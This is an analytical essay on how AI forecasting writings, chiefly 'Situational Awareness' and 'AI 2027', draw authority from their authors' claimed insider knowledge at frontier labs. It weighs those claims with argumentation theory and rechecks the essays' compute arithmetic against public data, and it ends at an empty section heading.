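# Claimed Insider Knowledge as a Source of Authority in AI Forecasting Essays

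## What counts as inside knowledge, and which forecasts claim it?

AI forecasting is the practice of estimating when AI systems will reach particular abilities and what will happen once they do. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do nearly every kind of intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Some forecasters survey researchers or build statistical models. Others write long essays, and several of the most widely read essayists used to work at a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Readers often treat that job as a reason to believe the forecast, and some authors invite them to. An insider credential is present or past work at a frontier lab that an author offers, or a reader takes, as a reason to believe a forecast.

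The earlier of the two main essays is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series published online on June 4, 2024. It predicts AI smarter than any of its readers by the end of the decade. Much of the rest depends on a nearer forecast, that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, takes AGI in the essay to mean technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI for about a year. He joined the Superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems far smarter than people, in 2023, according to Sharon Goldman's *Fortune* profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025). OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He maintains that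 he had only shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice, and that he was really fired for a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure.

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a scenario, a story of how the next few years might go. In it, an American company has built a superhuman coder (an AI system that out-programs people) by April 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. The four regard April 2027 as the last point in the story that comes close to a robust prediction. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had worked on scenario planning as a governance researcher at OpenAI. He had left by early June 2024, and on leaving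 he called for more transparency from the top AI companies. The biographies of the other three mention no job at a frontier lab, so the insider credential of "AI 2027" comes from Kokotajlo alone.

### Four things an insider might know

The word "insider" covers at least four kinds of knowledge, and they differ in how far someone outside can check them.

Most people think of inside knowledge as confidential facts, such as the results of unreleased models, training methods, or the number of chips a company owns. Several researchers told *Fortune*'s Goldman that at a holiday party, Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard it. Spokespeople for both men denied the exchange. Outsiders cannot check such a figure while the company keeps it secret, and in this case they cannot even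 establish whether anyone disclosed it.

Field knowledge is the practical understanding that people pick up by working in AI research. It isn't secret, but people seldom write it down. Aschenbrenner draws on it in a footnote answering sceptics who suspect that models do well on exams because the questions were in their training data. He replies that the labs work hard to keep test questions out, because they need good measurements to do good science. An outsider could test that claim, and he cites an analysis by Scale AI which found that the leading labs' models had not overfitted to the tests, though those of some smaller developers might have. Field knowledge is the easiest of the four kinds to check, since academics and researchers at rival companies have much of it too and can say when a claim is wrong.

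An insider may also know what colleagues believe. Aschenbrenner opens by reporting that conversation in San Francisco had moved within a year from $10 billion computing clusters to trillion-dollar ones, and he lists "SF-gossip" among his sources. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, described his essay as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations. A governance expert told *Fortune* that he had packaged what was already common wisdom inside the labs. A reporter or a survey can confirm that a belief is common, but an insider has no special access to whether it is true.

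The last kind of inside knowledge is how a lab makes decisions when safety, security and speed conflict. Saunders (2024), another former OpenAI employee, told a US Senate committee that he had resigned because he lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first there" (quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). Forecasts rely on this kind of judgement more than they may seem to. In "AI 2027", for instance, China steals the superhuman coder, and "AI 2027" considers it unlikely that security at any AGI company will soon be good enough to prevent such a theft. Outsiders can't check an insider's sense of what the company will do next, though they can check its past decisions when documents surface.

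### The argument from position to know

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher of argument, gave the name "argument from position to know" to the reasoning that leads from "he worked there" to "so believe him". It is one of his argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's *Argumentation Schemes* explains that these patterns support their conclusions only presumptively, which means that anyone who uses one must be ready to justify it under challenge or else withdraw the conclusion. In the version Walton published with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008, the scheme runs roughly as follows.

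- Major premise: source *a* is in a position to know about a subject *S*, and proposition *A* belongs to *S*.
- Minor premise: *a* asserts that *A* is true.
- Conclusion: *A* is true.

Three critical questions apply to this argument. Is *a* in a position to know whether *A* is true? Is *a* honest and reliable? Did *a* assert *A*? The source need not be an expert. A tourist relies on this argument when asking a resident the way to the station.

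Whether anyone is in a position to know *A* depends on what *A* states. Some OpenAI employees could know how many chips the company owned in 2023, just as a witness could, but nobody can know in this way that AGI will arrive by 2027, because 2027 has not happened yet. Working at a lab can make a forecaster a witness to some of the premises, but he is at most an expert on the step from those premises to the date. Walton has a separate scheme for experts, with harder questions.

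*On a Razor's Edge* (Walton, 2014) lists six questions to ask about an expert's claim. How credible is the source as an expert? Is the source an expert in the claim's field? What exactly did the source assert? Is the source personally trustworthy? Do other experts agree? Does the assertion rest on evidence? If a critic asks any of these and gets no adequate answer, the conclusion is suspended until someone supplies one. The second question is awkward for both essays, because work on controlling future systems or on governance scenarios is not obviously training in predicting the speed of AI progress, though Kokotajlo's scenario planning comes closer.

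When a former employee cannot produce his evidence, his word is no longer much of a reason to believe his claim, but the claim has not been refuted and may well be true. Walton borrows a similar case from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red but a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp removes the reason for thinking the object red without proving that it is some other colour.

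Some philosophers would give Aschenbrenner's word very little weight. Moti Mizrahi argues that appeals to expert opinion are weak in general, because studies find experts only slightly more accurate than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi considers only the barest form of the argument ("an expert says so, therefore it is so") and refuses to take further premises into account. Botting (2018) argues in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know* that even a good expert's testimony cannot justify more confidence in the listener than the expert has. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and concedes that it remains to be seen whether he and his circle are right about the next few years, so a reader who comes away certain is more confident than he is.

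### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Walton's questions help readers assess one expert at a time, but readers of AI forecasts usually face several who disagree. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice, who has no usable opinions about the subject, can justifiably trust one putative expert over another. He named five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

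Novices struggle to judge experts' arguments directly, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true. He suggests judging indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the novice may infer that the first probably knows more, even without following the details. Goldman warns that a smooth manner can mislead the novice here. Confidential evidence causes a further problem that he does not discuss, because this method depends on rivals being able to respond, and they cannot rebut evidence they have not seen.

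Agreement among experts counts for less than the number of experts suggests, and Goldman shows why with some simple probability. Let *H* be a hypothesis, *X* the fact that one expert believes it, and *Y* the fact that a second expert does. How far the two opinions together should move the novice depends on this ratio:

P(*X* and *Y* | *H*) / P(*X* and *Y* | not-*H*) = [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*)]

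The first bracket is the weight of the first expert alone, and the second is what the second expert adds. If she is just as likely to follow her colleague when he is wrong as when he is right, the second bracket equals 1 and her agreement adds nothing, whether she follows him 80% of the time or 40%. She adds weight only if she had some chance of catching a mistake, say because she ran her own experiment or looked for flaws in his reasoning.

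This matters in a community as small as the one Aschenbrenner describes, which he estimates at perhaps a few hundred people. He thanks Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky for formative discussions, and the "AI 2027" team thanks both men, among others, for reviewing its text. Because of this overlap, a reader cannot simply count the two essays as independent evidence, though it does not show that either essay took its views from the other or from Shulman and Karnofsky.

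Credentials are one kind of appraisal of expertise, and Goldman lists work experience among them, alongside academic degrees. An insider's job at OpenAI is a credential of this kind. It shows that OpenAI's staff judged him competent at the job they were filling, which is rather indirect evidence of skill at forecasting.

Goldman illustrates how interests can bias experts with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The study found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because the other experts a novice might consult have it too.

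Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Dated AI forecasts also become checkable with time, and both essays make some use of this. Aschenbrenner writes that the people around him correctly predicted the advances of the past few years. AI Futures Project mentions Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2022–2026, which in the project's own judgement "held up well".

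### Why a former employee may be unable to show the evidence

Former employees who decline to reveal what they know may have no choice, because confidentiality agreements still prohibit them from sharing company secrets after they leave. Even the employees who have campaigned against broad agreements of this kind accept that companies may protect trade secrets.

OpenAI's non-disparagement terms went further, because they restricted opinions as well as facts. Kelsey Piper described them in Vox (2024) on May 17, and Willison (2024) reproduced the key passage on his weblog the same day. The exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

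Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling equity, but said that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it, though he should have. The following Wednesday Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Business Insider singled out one that Altman had signed, dated April 10, 2023, and according to Gizmodo other senior executives had also signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. OpenAI then told Piper that it was contacting people who had signed the standard exit agreement to release them from the non-disparagement terms and assure them that it would not cancel their equity. Outsiders had no good way to confirm that everyone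 got the message, since anyone still under the old terms could not have said so.

The release left the duty to keep secrets in place. On June 4, 2024, the day Aschenbrenner's essay came out, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The letter said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how likely various harms are. It said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, while broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. Whistleblower Network News counted eleven signatories from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the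 thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

The letter is good evidence that many confidential facts exist and that people who know them feel unable to speak. But it is about risk, and the signatories never claim that the hidden information would change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive, so it supports a forecast less than a quick reading might suggest.

They asked companies to commit to four principles: dropping agreements that forbid criticism about risks, setting up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, allowing open criticism as long as trade secrets stay protected, and not retaliating against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. In its coverage of the letter, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee,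 with Altman as a member. These fall short of the independent channel in the second principle. In September 2024 Saunders, who had signed the letter, attached its text to his Senate testimony and asked for an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency. These would let people outside the labs see test results without relying on a former employee's word.

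## How do these essays present their authors as people who know?

"AI 2027" lists experience at OpenAI among the things that informed the scenario. Aschenbrenner emphasizes his position much more. In the introduction and final chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes as a member of a small circle that can see what is coming, but in the first chapter, where he argues for AGI by 2027, he tells readers they can work out the forecast for themselves.

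### The few hundred

Aschenbrenner opens his introduction by claiming that people can see the future first in San Francisco. He thinks most people who talk about AI have no idea what is about to hit them, and his examples are Nvidia analysts who think 2024 might be close to the peak and pundits who insist that a language model is "just predicting the next word". He contrasts them with "a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs", who have "situational awareness", a military term for understanding one's surroundings well enough to plan and act. He counts himself among these few hundred and ends the introduction with "Let me tell you what we see."

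Forecasters can only say what they expect, but the word "see" makes a forecast sound like a witness's testimony. This can lead readers to rely on the argument from position to know, which means accepting a claim because the person making it is in a position to know whether it is true.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner gives several reasons to trust his circle of AI insiders. He says that they are the smartest people he has ever met, that they are building the technology, and that they correctly predicted recent advances after being called crazy a few years ago. Readers can't check how smart these people are, and although past predictions could be checked, he names none in the introduction. He explains their success by saying that "they trusted the trendlines", which is a more modest claim than the setting suggests because it doesn't credit them with knowing secrets. He also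 leaves open whether they will be right again.

He hedges in the same way when he compares AI insiders with the physicists of the atomic bomb. They may go down in history like Leo Szilard, J. Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, or they may end up as an odd footnote. The comparison is flattering, since the physicists were right and knew things during the war that the public did not. But he opens his final chapter with a recollection by James Chadwick, who wrote the British government's 1941 report on the bomb. Chadwick remembers realising that the ideas could not stay peculiar to his group and that everybody would think of them before long, which suggests that what insiders know gives them only a head start.

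### Straight lines on a graph

In the first chapter, Aschenbrenner says that his forecast requires only a belief in "straight lines on a graph" and involves "no esoteric beliefs". He writes that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" once you step back and look at the trends.

The lines show effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He measures it in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Using public estimates, many of them from the research group Epoch AI, he estimates that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an OOM a year. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023) were 4.5 to 6 OOMs apart. He expects another 3 to 6 OOMs over the following four years, with a best guess of about 5. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues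 that another jump of that size could produce models as capable as experts with doctorates. He also expects large gains from what he calls "unhobbling", changes such as letting a model use tools or work through a problem step by step, but admits that these gains are the hardest to quantify.

Readers can check and correct Aschenbrenner's sum without knowing who he is. Half an OOM a year from each of two sources makes 4 OOMs in four years, one short of his best guess. Most of that gap disappears if the count starts in August 2022, the date his appendix gives for the end of GPT-4's training. The comparison with schoolchildren is a looser judgement, but anyone who had used GPT-4 could form a view of that too.

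He even explains his change of mind without mentioning what he saw at work. He used to doubt short timelines because it seemed unreasonable to single out this decade. He changed his mind when he came to think that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of over years. He estimates that the 2020s will add roughly 10 OOMs, after which growth must slow because nobody can keep multiplying spending at this rate. If AGI needs some unknown number of OOMs, this decade therefore has an unusually large share of the probability. He grants that he and the reader "can reasonably disagree" about the median date.

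Readers who follow the trendlines have to trust Epoch AI's data and assume that the trends will continue, but they can ignore where the author worked. To accept a claim about what "we see", they have to trust the author and his friends. His membership of the few hundred therefore adds support only if the trendlines aren't enough to justify the forecast.

The two can be reconciled if the few hundred were simply the people who took public trends seriously before everyone else did. Their success would then be evidence for their method, which outsiders could use without them. This fits most of what he writes about them, but it doesn't explain why people who had only read public graphs should be concentrated in the labs, unless those who believed the graphs went to work there. In that case, their jobs are a sign of what they already believed and little evidence of what they learned afterwards.

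Some readers trust a forecast both for its author's insider knowledge and for the simplicity of its argument. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* credits Aschenbrenner with "insider situational awareness" and, two paragraphs later, urges readers to take the forecast seriously because his argument is "so straightforward". It then restates that argument in two steps, neither of which requires insider knowledge: another five OOMs are possible by 2027, and they should bring a comparable increase in ability.

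### Where Aschenbrenner leaves the graph

Aschenbrenner first relies on insiders when he considers whether a data shortage might end the trend he projects. Language models learn from text, and the labs were running out of it. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common Crawl, a huge copy of the web, contains only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates, and repeating the same text helps only up to a point. Past growth is a poor guide to whether researchers can get around a new shortage, so he reports that insiders "seem to be very bullish" and quotes a podcast in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses that data will not be a blocker. He notes that the research results that could settle the matter are proprietary.

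He makes this switch openly. He also gives an argument that outsiders can judge for themselves. He says models skim a textbook once, whereas students stop, try problems and discuss them, so models should be able to learn more from the same text. He concedes a "very real chance" that progress stalls.

In the second chapter, on how AI systems might speed up AI research, he appeals to insiders again. He thinks nearly every OpenAI researcher would agree that ten copies of Alec Radford, one of the company's most productive researchers, could quickly solve very many of its problems. This is field knowledge at best, and he cites no one for it. His forecast that the US government will take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028 is an idea he brought to his circle rather than one he learned from it. He had been raising it with friends in San Francisco for a year, and most of them had never considered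 it, though they tended to find it obvious once he explained it.

The largest change comes in the last few pages. He asks readers to suppose that he and the other "SF-folk" are right, since they are the people who invented and built the technology. This is a fairly modest use of the credential, and he then admits that he has almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong. On the next page he writes that AGI is no longer a matter of "theoretical extrapolations", although in the first chapter he called his case "merely trend extrapolation". He writes "I can see it" twice, and says he can basically tell the reader which cluster will train AGI and when it will be built, roughly which algorithms will go into it, how to solve the remaining problems, and who will matter.

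He then names none of these things. The next sentences are about how well his bet on Nvidia has done and how heavy the burdens of history are. The closest he comes in the first chapter is a cluster costing $100 billion or more that Microsoft and OpenAI were rumoured to be planning, and a few approaches that researchers were "purportedly" trying, such as having models learn from data they generate themselves. Readers have to take his word that he knew more than that, and if he didn't, the closing claim is exaggerated. The passage is better evidence of how sure he feels than of what he knows. He says he had taken these ideas seriously for years, but that they now feel "extremely visceral". A forecast can come to feel more real because the evidence has improved or because everyone nearby believes it.

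### Is it a conspiracy narrative?

One critic, who sees no evidence that AGI is near, reads Aschenbrenner's introduction as a conspiracy narrative in which the world is asleep and a few enlightened people know what is really happening. The critic argues that the comparison with the atomic scientists makes this narrative more credible by linking it to a real secret project, which AI research does not resemble. The Manhattan Project was an organised effort to build one weapon, while thousands of people in universities and competing companies work on AI. The critic worries most that the narrative lets people dismiss opponents without answering them, because anyone who disagrees must still be asleep. The critic does not accuse Aschenbrenner of bad faith.

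Some of Aschenbrenner's wording supports this reading. He writes that the world will "wake up" and accuses pundits of "willful blindness". The final chapter supports it more strongly, describing the "few folks behind the scenes" who appear once "the facade comes off".

Aschenbrenner differs from conspiracy theorists, who usually claim that someone is hiding the truth. He claims that the evidence is public and that most people haven't bothered to add it up. The people behind the scenes in his account are not in control. They are "desperately trying to keep things from falling apart", and he is most frightened that there is "no crack team" coming to help. He also doesn't treat every opponent as unaware. One footnote gives a selective list, which readers can check, of sceptics whose predictions failed. It includes the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet in January 2023 that no AI would get an A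 on his midterm exams by 2029 and saw GPT-4 do it within months.

The critic also objects that nobody can prove an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems) will not happen, whereas physicists could test a nuclear chain reaction. That objection is fair for the open-ended claim but much less so for "AGI by 2027", which will be shown wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by then. On the whole, Aschenbrenner's hedges clear him of claiming secret and infallible knowledge. They do little to soften his tone, because he admits that his circle may be wrong but hardly considers that people outside it may understand the question.

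Readers who replied to the critic disagreed about whether the tone matters. One agreed that it does, because people who feel they are gaining access to secret knowledge can be less inclined to examine the technical argument. Another found Aschenbrenner's claims highly plausible and thought it foolish to dismiss them over their style when people close to the technology might be right. The critic answered that they had not been trying to debunk the claims, and that anyone who believes AGI is near should want a messenger who does not sound like a conspiracy theorist. The second reader is right that a forecast can be true however its author presents it, but the appeal to people close to the technology relies on the same trust in insiders that the critic was questioning.

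### Two warnings from 2026

An author can also claim to know by being near the labs without working in one. Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that makes an AI writing tool. He published "Something Big Is Happening" on his personal blog on February 9, 2026, and it drew more than 80 million views within days, according to Losey's reply, *Something Big Is Happening*. Two days later, *Fortune* published a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), in which he writes that "a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies" are shaping the future. Aschenbrenner gives the same number, but Shumer places himself outside the group and says people like him are only "close enough to feel the ground shake first".

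He offers testimony about his own job. He says he describes an app to an AI system, leaves for four hours and comes back to finished work that needs no corrections. "We're not making predictions", he insists, because this has already happened to him. He is in a position to know how his own working day goes, and readers can test a version of the claim themselves by following his advice to pay $20 a month and spend an hour a day trying the same tools.

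Shumer writes that no job done on a computer is safe in the medium term. For the timing, he relies on "the people building these systems", including Amodei, who predicts that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Shumer reports firsthand what happened to his own programming work, but he relays other people's forecasts about other jobs. His evidence about law comes mainly from a managing partner who uses AI for hours every day and expects it to do most of his work before long.

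Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Shumer's evidence is "almost entirely personal", and that markets, regulation and liability rules govern how AI spreads, unlike the COVID pandemic he compares it to. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a rebuttal that reuses his title, accept that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed but call his tone and other conclusions irresponsible. A reader can believe everything Shumer reports about his Monday and still reject his forecast for accountants. But Shumer leaves little room for this, writing that anyone who still thinks progress has stalled hasn't used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is remembering 2024. The criticism made of Aschenbrenner fits this claim better than it fits much of *Situational Awareness*.

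Jacob Coxon had the credential that Shumer lacked. When he resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, he said on X that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his thread at length. The thread contains no graphs, and its best-known claim is that the developers of AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that senior people express fear in private but use calmer words with the press.

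Colleagues can confirm or deny a claim like that. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, quickly replied in public that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he also conceded that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His reply makes it hard to doubt that the fear is real, but it is weaker support for Coxon's dates, because the next decade runs until 2036. Coxon also told WIRED that "the consensus is that the next year or two is crunch time for humanity", and said he was quoting colleagues at Anthropic. Hubinger did not address that deadline, and an outsider can't tell how many colleagues agree with it.

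Coxon claims no secret knowledge of the technology. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said publicly what researchers discuss among themselves. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, called him a whistleblower anyway, and the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributed his alarm to "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". Those three years covered both companies, and he had been at Anthropic for only four months, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what companies might do as the pressure to win increases, so this concern was also a forecast.

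## Did "Situational Awareness" use non-public information?

According to Aschenbrenner's disclaimer, it did not. He writes that although he used to work at OpenAI, everything in the series comes from publicly available information, his own ideas, "general field-knowledge, or SF-gossip". The disclaimer comes before the introduction in the PDF but below the table of contents on the website, where readers reach "Let me tell you what we see" first.

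Aschenbrenner never says that everything in the essay is public, so his assurance is weaker than it seems. The sources he lists include field knowledge, which can cover whatever he learned at OpenAI that the company did not treat as secret, and gossip, which can include other people's secrets. If an engineer tells a friend how many chips her employer has ordered, the number is still non-public information. He thanks Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, among others, for "formative discussions", so the gossip he heard was probably better informed than most.

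A former employee also has a good reason to write such a sentence even if it isn't true, since admitting to using confidential material would risk a lawsuit. "Situational Awareness" doesn't say which claims come from which kind of source, so readers who want to know have to check whether a published source is enough to support each claim.

### What he cites

Most of the figures in "I. From GPT-4 to AGI", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that argues for AGI by 2027, come from Epoch AI. The chapter takes the growth in training compute from Epoch AI's database of models. For the growth in algorithmic efficiency, it cites a 2022 study of image recognition by Erdil and Besiroglu and later work by Epoch AI on language models. Its chip counts come from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, and JP Morgan. It links to the news site The Information for the largest planned cluster, and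 cites a 2021 paper by Jones on the board game Hex for the possible gains from letting a model think longer.

| Claim | Source he gives | Public in June 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute grows by about 0.5 OOM a year | Epoch AI's database | Yes |
| GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 | OpenAI's technical report | Yes |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips | SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others | Yes, as outside estimates |
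| Microsoft and OpenAI are planning a $100 billion cluster | The Information | Yes, as a press report of unannounced plans |
| Someone is building a 1-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait | "Rumors" | He gives no source |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows by about 0.5 OOM a year | Erdil and Besiroglu; Epoch AI | Yes, but without the labs' latest gains |
| Google's Minerva model costs 2 to 3 times as much to run as GPT-4 | A "knowledgeable friend" | No |
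| A shortage of text will probably not stop progress | Dario Amodei on a podcast, plus his own argument | The opinion, yes; the labs' results, no |
| Extra thinking time can replace some training | Jones | Yes, for a board game |
| China could probably steal AGI even from a lab that had rushed to improve its security | An unnamed security expert | No |
| About five more OOMs could produce an AI researcher | His comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4 | It is his own judgement |

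Some of the public numbers were originally secret. OpenAI never published the number of chips it used for GPT-4, and it had not announced a $100 billion cluster. Journalists and analysts get such numbers partly through leaks, so anyone who reads the trade press indirectly learns leaked information. This makes the boundary between public and private information less clear than the disclaimer suggests, but it also means that Aschenbrenner hardly needed his old job to learn these things.

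The friend's estimate looks more suspicious, because a good guess at GPT-4's running cost would depend on its size, which OpenAI had not published. Aschenbrenner uses the estimate in a footnote on how fast AI was getting cheaper, which compares what different models cost to get about half of a set of competition mathematics problems right. Minerva needed 64 attempts at each problem, from which it took the most common answer, while GPT-4 did about as well without repeated attempts. The system reads each question only once, so 64 attempts cost less than 64 times as much as one. If writing the answer makes up a third of the cost of one attempt, 64 attempts cost 2/3 + 64/3, or 22 times as much, which he rounds to 20. By his cautious estimate, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash then cut the cost by another factor of 30, for a total of 600, or "nearly 3 OOMs" (orders of magnitude).

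"Situational Awareness" mentions the friend's factor of 2 to 3 but leaves it out of that calculation to be conservative. The calculation is only an illustration and isn't used in the forecast, so the number in the chapter that most plausibly came from someone with private knowledge has no effect on the predicted date of AGI.

Inside figures would have helped Aschenbrenner most with algorithmic efficiency. He complains that the labs do not publish their data on it, and that Epoch AI's estimate for language models has wide error bars and misses recent gains. Somebody at OpenAI presumably knew how much more efficient GPT-4's training was than GPT-3's, but he tries to infer it from OpenAI's prices. GPT-4 launched at about the same price as GPT-3 despite being far more capable. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a published rule for dividing compute between model size and training data,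 size should grow by half as many orders of magnitude as effective compute. Bigger models cost more to run, so if the price stayed flat, better algorithms must have offset the increase, which suggests that they supplied roughly half of the total gain.

Aschenbrenner calls this calculation naive and lists ways in which it is wrong. This would be an odd approach for someone drawing on the true figure, unless he knew the figure but could not publish it. In that case, he could find a published estimate that agreed with it and cite that instead, and readers could not tell from the text. They can establish only that the public evidence is enough to support the number.

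### Adding up the OOMs

The forecast is the sum of two ranges. For computing power, Situational Awareness treats another 2 OOMs by the end of 2027 as very likely and about 3 as plausible. For algorithms, Aschenbrenner expects 1 to 3 OOMs, with a best guess of 2. The possible totals are:

- 2 from compute + 1 from algorithms = 3
- 2 from compute + 2 from algorithms = 4
- 3 from compute + 2 from algorithms = 5
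- 3 from compute + 3 from algorithms = 6

Aschenbrenner's overall best guess is an increase of about 5 orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. But the increase in compute that he calls very likely and his best guess for algorithmic progress add up to only 4, or 10,000-fold. Reaching 5 requires either the larger cluster or algorithmic progress at the top of his range.

The missing OOM matters because his argument depends on repeating an earlier jump. By his count, GPT-2 and GPT-4 were 4.5 to 6 OOMs apart, so an increase of 5 falls within that range but an increase of 4 falls below it. Readers can also check the earlier jump. He says that GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2. The Epoch AI figures in his own table, 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 and 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, give a similar range of 2,000 to 10,000. Either way, bigger computers contributed 3.3 to 4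 OOMs of the earlier jump, and he expects them to contribute only 2 to 3 next time.

*Situational Awareness* cites The Information's report on a rumoured Microsoft and OpenAI project as evidence for the larger cluster. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* adds that the companies were reportedly aiming for 2028. If that is right, the cluster would arrive after the end of 2027, and someone would still have to train a model on it.

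The August 2022 starting date is a better defence than the rumour. From then, growth of 0.5 OOM a year gives about 2.7 OOMs of compute by the end of 2027, and algorithms add 2 more, for a total of 4.7. The same trend reaches 3 OOMs in August 2028, and *Situational Awareness* accordingly dates the cluster of that size to "~2028" in the table in its chapter on clusters. Ignoring the rumour therefore changes the estimate very little. Even if we assume the smaller cluster, we lose only one of the five OOMs, and the evidence for that one had been published in a newspaper.

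The starting point also rests on public numbers. *Fortune*'s party story concerned OpenAI's stock of chips, but Aschenbrenner takes the size of GPT-4's cluster from outside analysts and estimates its cost in two ways. Renting 25,000 A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years comes to roughly $500 million. Buying the equivalent, about 10,000 of the newer H100s at $25,000 each, comes to $250 million, and since chips make up about half the cost of a cluster, the total is again about $500 million.

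### An audit with public data

In June 2025, Nathan Delisle published a quantitative audit of these sums using only public data. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) describes the audit as "driver-by-driver". Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported growth of half an OOM a year from each source.

xAI's Grok 3 used about a third of an order of magnitude more raw compute than the trend predicted, and recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic used a third to half an order of magnitude less. The largest disclosed training clusters had about 100,000 to 150,000 chips, while Aschenbrenner's table implied about 300,000 by then. Delisle blamed the shortfall on wiring, cooling and power, since companies had bought enough chips. Total investment and chip production were close to the predicted levels.

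The audit is weaker on algorithms. Delisle multiplied together the published savings from better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model during training), architectures that use only part of the model at a time, and cleaner data. Cautious figures gave a factor of about 3.5 and optimistic ones about 10. He converted these into 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year by spreading them over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 27 months before the audit. Over 27 months, the same gains amount to 0.24 to 0.44 OOM a year, which is below Aschenbrenner's figure. One reader added that optimisers with impressive claimed savings are seldom used in large training runs. But the labs keep their best methods secret, so published savings may understate the real ones.

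Delisle shows that a patient outsider can check most of the inputs, which implies that one could have assembled them in 2024. Aschenbrenner may still have had private reasons for believing the numbers he chose, which an audit of the inputs can't reveal. The audit also doesn't cover whether more effective compute produces proportionally more capable models.

### From OOMs to an AI researcher

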